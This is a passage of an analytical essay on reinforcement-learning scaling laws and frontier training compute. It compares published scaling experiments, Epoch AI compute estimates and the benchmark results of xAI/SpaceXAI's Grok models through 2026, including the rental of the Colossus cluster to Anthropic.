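In September 2025, researchers began publishing series of controlled experiments, which xAI and OpenAI had not done. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied pretraining, which was practical because its models only played chess. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026)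 tested how well curves fitted early in training predict later scores in several subjects.

| Study | Models and range | Fitted curve | Test of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 63 trained models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Error falls as a power of compute | Smaller models predicted how fast the largest would improve |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, up to 100,000 GPU-hours | S-shaped | The first 50,000 hours predicted the rest |
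| Shen and colleagues | Chess models, 5 million to 1 billion parameters, 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP of reinforcement learning | Accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute | The formula predicted runs left out of the fit |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, 350 training steps | S-shaped and logarithmic | Reliable in mathematics up to twice the fitted compute, less so in coding and planning |

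Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their study. They measured the share of answers that were correct on 1,000 mathematics problems that they kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows.

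The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a larger change than the difference of about two points between repeated runs of the final recipe. Some methods that did well with little compute had lower ceilings. Many other choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These results support Epoch's point that better methods can change the slope. They also make a 2024 curve from OpenAI a poor guide to what another developer would get with a different method.

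Settings also need to change with the compute budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of dividing the same compute between more attempts per problem, more problems per step and more steps, using about 120,000 H200 hours in total. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easy problems, 512 attempts did best, even though 2,048 were also tried. A developer who trained for longer with settings chosen for a small run would get less than the full return.

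The experiments can't show whether returns continue at Grok 4's scale. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the logarithmic and S-shaped curves were often almost indistinguishable over the range they fitted, and separated only when training continued. The run on mathematics alone then stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, while the run that included coding problems began to level off. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made accurate predictions in two game environments for up to 100 times more compute, but argued that scaling laws need not exist in every environment.

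Grok 4 is well beyond any of these ranges. Khatri and colleagues' longest run, on GB200s, was equivalent to about 250,000 H100-hours by Epoch's conversion. Grok 4's reinforcement learning would be about 800 times as large if it used the 200 million H100-hours reported for Grok 3.

The leading developers publish little of their data that would help settle the argument. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy on training problems rises with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rises smoothly, but Meta doesn't say how much compute a step took. Meta also penalised long answers during training, and on some tests the model learned to solve the same problems with significantly fewer tokens before its answers lengthened again. A developer can therefore use part of the gain from reinforcement learning to shorten answers,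 which makes the rising cost per question less inevitable than Ord suggested.

### Better base models and rarer solutions

Ord and Epoch both compared returns to pretraining and reinforcement learning as if the two were independent, but in the experiments each stage affected the other. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pretraining reached higher accuracy with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and improved faster as that amount increased. They saw the same pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model on between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

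Size helps less and less, though. Tan and colleagues fitted error for each model size as:

log(error) = −k × log(compute) + constant

A larger k means the model learns faster. If k were 0.1, ten times more compute would remove about 21% of the errors. In the experiments, k rose with model size but began to level off above 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because each step needed less compute and it could take more of them.

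In the chess experiments, the best share of FLOP for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. On the equal-chip-time reading, Grok 4's share was 17% to 25%. This similarity means little, because Grok 4 used millions of times more compute and was not a chess model. But the chess results suggest that a developer with a growing budget should use more compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning share can rise while more pretraining still helps.

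The experiments also bear on the LessWrong commenter's question about ceilings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after reinforcement learning. Training usually made the first attempt more accurate but reduced the number of mathematics problems that the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. It also raised the ceiling, measured as success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. Independent attempts aren't the same as one long answer, so the experiments test only part of the commenter's claim.

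### Memory and the size of the model

Hardware limits may also explain why developers applied reinforcement learning mainly to smaller models. A model can generate practice answers efficiently only if a group of closely connected chips has enough memory for all its weights and for many answers at once. The five H100 servers needed to hold a model of Grok 4's reported size would have only 200 gigabytes left for answers, so xAI would have needed more servers.

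Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one server, with over 13,000 gigabytes of memory. The same model fits in one rack and leaves about 10,000 gigabytes free. Musk announced the GB200s at Colossus 13 days after xAI released Grok 4, so most of Grok 4's reinforcement learning probably ran on the older servers.

GPT-4.5 may have been even harder to train this way. If the best ratio for a mixture of experts is around 120 tokens per active parameter, a compute-optimal model trained with 3e26 FLOP would have about 650 billion active parameters. If an eighth of the parameters were active, the total would be 5.2 trillion, too many to fit on eight H100 servers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size, but a model this large would have been slow and expensive to run on the servers OpenAI had in early 2025. That would fit GPT-4.5's high price and could explain the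 slow experiments in Epoch's account.

Older servers could run reinforcement learning on large models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, using 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Older servers limit efficiency, however, and new racks can improve it. If new racks doubled the number of operations per chip-hour, a developer at Grok 4's parity point could do ten times as much reinforcement learning for three times the old budget, instead of 5.5 times. This saving would occur only once, and the next tenfold increase would still require nearly ten times the budget.

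### What Grok 4 adds to each case

Grok 4 supports Ord's argument about cost better than his argument about slopes. It is the only leading model of 2025 whose developer said publicly that reinforcement learning had reached the scale of pretraining, but Ord could not estimate a slope from it.

Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 (Think) gives a rough slope, since xAI reported a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between them. Both AIME scores are near the top of the scale, which makes percentages misleading, so the odds of a correct answer are a better measure. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, or by 2 for each of Ord's four tenfold increases. The AIME score rose from 77.3% for Grok 3 (Think) to 91.7% for Grok 4, which multiplies the odds by 3.2.

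That looks like a better return than Ord's rule predicts. But if the effective increase was 60-fold, as xAI's claimed efficiency gain may imply, the odds rose 1.9-fold per tenfold increase, which matches the rule almost exactly. Neither figure is precise, because the exam has only 30 questions and Grok 4 had other advantages over the older model. Still, Grok 4's results don't suggest that returns had collapsed at parity.

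Grok 4's results give little support to Epoch's more favourable exchange rate, though. The model only matched o3 on Epoch's combined index, and GPT-5 soon passed it, apparently with far less training compute. If compute for reinforcement learning were the main constraint, xAI should have had a clear lead. The results fit better with Epoch's broader view that developers also need good training problems and time for experiments. xAI had plenty of chips, but less than five months between Grok 3 and Grok 4 to learn how to use them for reinforcement learning.

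## 2026: Grok's successors and the growth of training compute

Grok 4's training run remained the largest known for much longer than past growth would suggest. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, Epoch still named its training run the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. In the meantime xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released a smaller model that beat Grok 4, missed its target date for a much larger one, and rented the original Colossus to a competitor.

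### Grok's place on the trend

The table starts from Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023, and applies Epoch's central growth rate and the two ends of its 90% interval.

| Date | At 4 times a year | At 5 times a year | At 6 times a year | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.0e26 | 4.6e26 | 6.5e26 | Grok 3, 3e26 to 4.6e26 |
| July 2025 | 5.3e26 | 9.0e26 | 1.4e27 | Grok 4, 3.6e26 to 6e26 |
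| September 2026 | 2.7e27 | 5.9e27 | 1.1e28 | Still Grok 4 |

Grok 3 was on the trend. Grok 4 came out five months later with about the same amount of pretraining, so on most estimates it was slightly below the trend line for fourfold annual growth. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run by September 2026 would be about twelve times as large as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, the compute used in the largest run had grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since GPT-4.

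The trend describes the largest training runs, which for most of this period did not produce the best models. In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by 56 over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 3 times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

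If Epoch is right, Grok 4 used at least five or six times as much training compute as most competing models. The finding is partly a judgement, since Epoch's list gave no compute figure for o3. But it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion that xAI followed the compute trend in 2025 and most of its stronger rivals did not.

### Why nobody could name a larger run

Epoch AI can rank only the runs it can estimate. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training of closed models after early 2025 is limited. Epoch doesn't use its benchmark-based method for reasoning models, and by 2026 the leading models were reasoning models. Grok 4 held the record partly because xAI had talked about its compute.

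The September statement may also be somewhat out of date. It appears in a short list of findings on Epoch's website, and a neighbouring entry still described the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already public by 21 September, and a year earlier Epoch had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Since GPT-4.5 may have used about as much as Grok 3, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a very large increase over GPT-4.5 to pass Grok 4.

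Chips were an obstacle to a training run of 1e27 FLOP in early 2025, but much less of one a year later. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run of that size needs about 320,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The run would therefore have taken 83% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 and 18% a year later. Matching Epoch's figure for Grok 4 would have taken half as many chips.

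Anthropic also had access to enough hardware. The largest data centre that Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. In a single 90-day training run, it could complete about 2.2e27 FLOP, more than four times Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

Companies had other uses for their chips, though. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, said that a developer wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run. Since experiments don't count towards training compute, a company can multiply its research spending without moving up the list.

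Reinforcement learning falls far short of explaining a factor of twelve, because its compute counts towards the total. Moving chip time to reinforcement learning still lowers a run's FLOP count, since each chip completes perhaps a third to a fifth as many operations per hour as in pretraining. A developer that split its chip time evenly between the two stages would record 33% to 40% fewer FLOP than one that spent it all on pretraining.

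Pretraining growth probably paused at the companies with the best models. Reasoning training gave them larger gains for less money, as OpenAI had found with GPT-5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining growth was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer in late 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. He also thought it unrealistic to release a model a hundred times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A release every three years might be feasible, since that would require about fivefold annual growth.

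The pause explains 2024 and 2025 well but 2026 less well, because the chip shortage had eased and Epoch had expected reinforcement learning to require substantial compute within about a year. Secrecy seems the more likely reason that Grok 4 kept its record in 2026. Several companies may well have passed 5e26 FLOP by then, but it is much less clear that any had reached the 5.9e27 FLOP that the trend predicted. You's forecast is some evidence that none had, though it covered only pretraining.

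Secrecy also makes Epoch AI's earlier forecast hard to test. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Grok 3 was then the first model it had estimated above that level. The projection is based on a dataset of models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so a low count in 2027 could mean that developers trained fewer large models than expected or that they disclosed less about them.

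### Grok 4.5: half the parameters, better scores

xAI's AI work continued under the name SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, almost exactly a year after Grok 4. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, describes it as a joint launch with Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX was about to acquire.

Musk said Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). That is half the roughly 3 trillion he had given for Grok 4. The model between the two therefore had about 500 billion, so xAI cut its models to about a sixth of Grok 4's size before making them larger again.

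The smaller model was clearly better on the tests where the two can be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* reports that it scored 42.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the 24% the firm had measured for Grok 4. On GPQA it scored 93.1%, compared with 87.5% for Grok 4, or about 45% fewer errors. Both tests had been public for a year longer by then, so some questions or discussions of them may have entered the training data, but leaks would have to be extensive to produce an 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

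A model with half the parameters hasn't necessarily used half the compute, so Grok 4.5's smaller size doesn't show that scale had stopped mattering. SpaceXAI didn't publish the number of active parameters or training tokens. If an eighth of Grok 4.5's parameters were active, it would have needed about 267 trillion tokens to use the 3e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4's pretraining, which is hard to believe. If half were active, about 67 trillion tokens would be enough, which is believable. Grok 4.5 probably used less pretraining compute than Grok 4, but it could have had considerably more reinforcement learning, and xAI had twelve months to do it.

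Epoch raises another problem with measuring the compute behind small models. A developer can train a small model on text written by a larger one, but the usual total for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. If SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on answers from Grok 4 or from larger unreleased models, Grok 4.5 benefited from some of their training compute, which the usual total would not include.

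Even without these complications, a year of better methods could account for the result. If better methods multiply the value of compute by four each year, as tmychow assumed, xAI could have matched Grok 4 in July 2026 with a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. Under that assumption, we would roughly expect a half-size model to beat Grok 4 after twelve months. The result shows that methods and data improve quickly, but not how much better a 3-trillion-parameter model trained with the same methods would have been.

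Grok 4.5's results suggest that size still helped with knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, it answered 52% of questions correctly, compared with 35% for Grok 4.3. It also guessed more often when it lacked the answer, and its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis describes both changes as common in larger models. They fit the earlier pattern of Grok 3 beating Grok 3 mini mainly on SimpleQA, although here too the newer model had advantages besides size.

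The effect of better data is clearer in coding, because it had been one of Grok 4's weaknesses. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained alongside Cursor, scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while using 1.9 million tokens per task against GPT-5.5's 6.2 million. Its price per output token was 60% lower than Grok 4's. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, had told Transformer in 2025 that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" with Grok. Grok 4.5 seems to be a response to that criticism, or to the cost of running a 3-trillion-parameter model.

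### Catching up, then falling behind

Grok 4.5 entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, in fourth place with 54 points, but soon dropped lower. By 17 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Musk had called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model", after Anthropic's line of large models. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI claimed the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest.

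The next version, Grok 4.6, came closer to the lead than any Grok since the summer of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points in August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7, after more training on SpaceX data, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

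It did not. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, says that the model has a new, larger base and had a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, many of them taking hours. SpaceXAI compared it with an older OpenAI model and with Claude Fable 5.1 on seven tests. These are the four on which Fable 5.1 won:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
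|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks at a command line) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, rating) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |

Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on the other three, which covered legal work, electrical engineering and another set of programming tasks. It also cost a fifth as much per input token and about an eighth as much per output token. The improvement over Grok 4.6 is large, especially on Terminal-Bench, but SpaceXAI changed the base model, the length of reinforcement learning and the mix of tasks at the same time. As with Grok 4, nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from additional compute.

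In October Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The old and new scores can't be compared directly, but the new index was much less favourable to Grok 4.6.

| Model | Older index, August 2026 | New index, October 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 31 |
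| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 50 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and the models below it when it launched the new index. The score of 31 comes from *Grok 4.6*, the firm's page on that model. The page does not specify the index version, but the score must be from the new one if the same model had 61 before. The median on that page for models in Grok 4.6's price range is 43.

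Grok 4.6 went from two points behind the leader to 27 behind, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. Differences between the tests probably explain the rest. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, level with the best models, but 20.3% on version 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored nearly three times as much. The older test had become too easy to separate the leading models, so Grok's deficit on long tasks hardly showed. Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had aimed Grok 4's training at familiar kinds of test, which could also help explain Grok 4.6's results, but a model can do badly on hard private tests even if its developer didn't train it for the public ones.

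Grok 4.7 would presumably score higher than 31, given how much it gained on Terminal-Bench and AA-Briefcase, both of which count towards the new index. On 10 November, when asked whether its successor, Grok 4.8, then in testing, could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). This concession is fairly reliable because Musk has usually claimed too much for his models.

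### Waiting for Grok 5

Musk added that Grok 5 should be able to beat Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months. In November 2025 he had told investors that it would have 6 trillion parameters and handle text, images, video and audio, and that it had about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence. At the end of 2025 the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased by 7 December 2026.

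In April 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2, the company's newer Memphis cluster, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he told SpaceX investors that the company intended to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, to make the world's best AI engineer.

The following rough estimate of how far these models would raise the compute record assumes that they have the same share of active parameters as Grok 3 and that Grok 3's pretraining took 3e26 FLOP. If the number of training tokens stays the same, compute rises in proportion to model size. If SpaceXAI also increases the tokens in proportion to size, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, compute rises with the square of the size.

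| Total parameters | Pretraining FLOP, same tokens as Grok 3 | Pretraining FLOP, tokens increased in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 6e26 | 1.2e27 |
| 10 trillion | 1e27 | 3.3e27 |

Each of these runs would exceed Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, though one would do so only slightly. None would reach the fivefold trend, which implies nearly 9e27 FLOP by December 2026. Reinforcement learning would add to the totals, but closing the gap would take about 1.7 times as much compute as pretraining in the largest run and more than six times as much in the others. SpaceXAI has not published the final model's active parameter count or training compute, so the table gives only an idea of the scale.

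Musk's statements suggest that software was one cause of the delay. In December he said the company had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models in C and C++, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship. If The Information's figure of 11% utilisation at xAI was even roughly right, better software could have added as much training compute for SpaceXAI as a second cluster of the same size, so it makes sense that the company stopped to write it. Grok 5 will be a poor test of the effect of size alone because its software, data and base model will also be new.

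### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

xAI had meanwhile found another use for its chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent the whole of the original Colossus, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator puts the chips covered by the agreement at about 325,000, according to 新智元.

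The original Colossus supplies about 2.6 billion H100-hours a year, more than six times what Grok 4's training took on the equal-chip-time estimate. If the $15 billion covered only that site, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-hour, nearly three times the rate Epoch used for Grok 4's training. The payment also covers part of Colossus 2, so the real price is lower by an unknown amount, but Epoch thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium. Chip rental prices had also risen by about 30% that year.

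For most of Grok 3's and Grok 4's development, xAI had the largest known site in the world, while Anthropic and OpenAI owned very little of the hardware they used. Yet by October 2026, those two companies had the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index. SpaceX was renting capacity to one of them and, according to Epoch AI, to Google as well. This doesn't fit a simple account of scaling, in which a company with a very large cluster would keep it and train the best model.

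Ownership and the size of a single site turn out to be poor measures of how much compute a developer has to work with. Epoch's estimates for December 2025 count everything each company used, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
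| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

By this measure SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The three companies at the top of the table also had the three highest-ranked model families the following October, which looks like good evidence that compute matters. But the order within the top three was different, and Anthropic led the index with perhaps two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity. Moonshot AI fits the pattern worst. It is not among the five developers that Epoch thinks probably have the most compute, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index, 15 points more than the older Grok 4.6.

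Good models also lead to more compute. According to Epoch, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for coding and other agent work. Anthropic needed chips to serve those customers and could pay for them. SpaceXAI had a large cluster and weaker demand, so the same chips were worth more to Anthropic. A comparison of compute and model quality at the end of 2026 would therefore partly measure how well each company's earlier models had sold.

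SpaceXAI rented out its older cluster while training a 10-trillion-parameter model on the new one, so the lease doesn't show that it had stopped believing in scale. It gave up the equivalent of about half the compute it had been using at the end of 2025, and within three months it released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, its most competitive models in a year. But Epoch reported that it was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than twice what it had used before.
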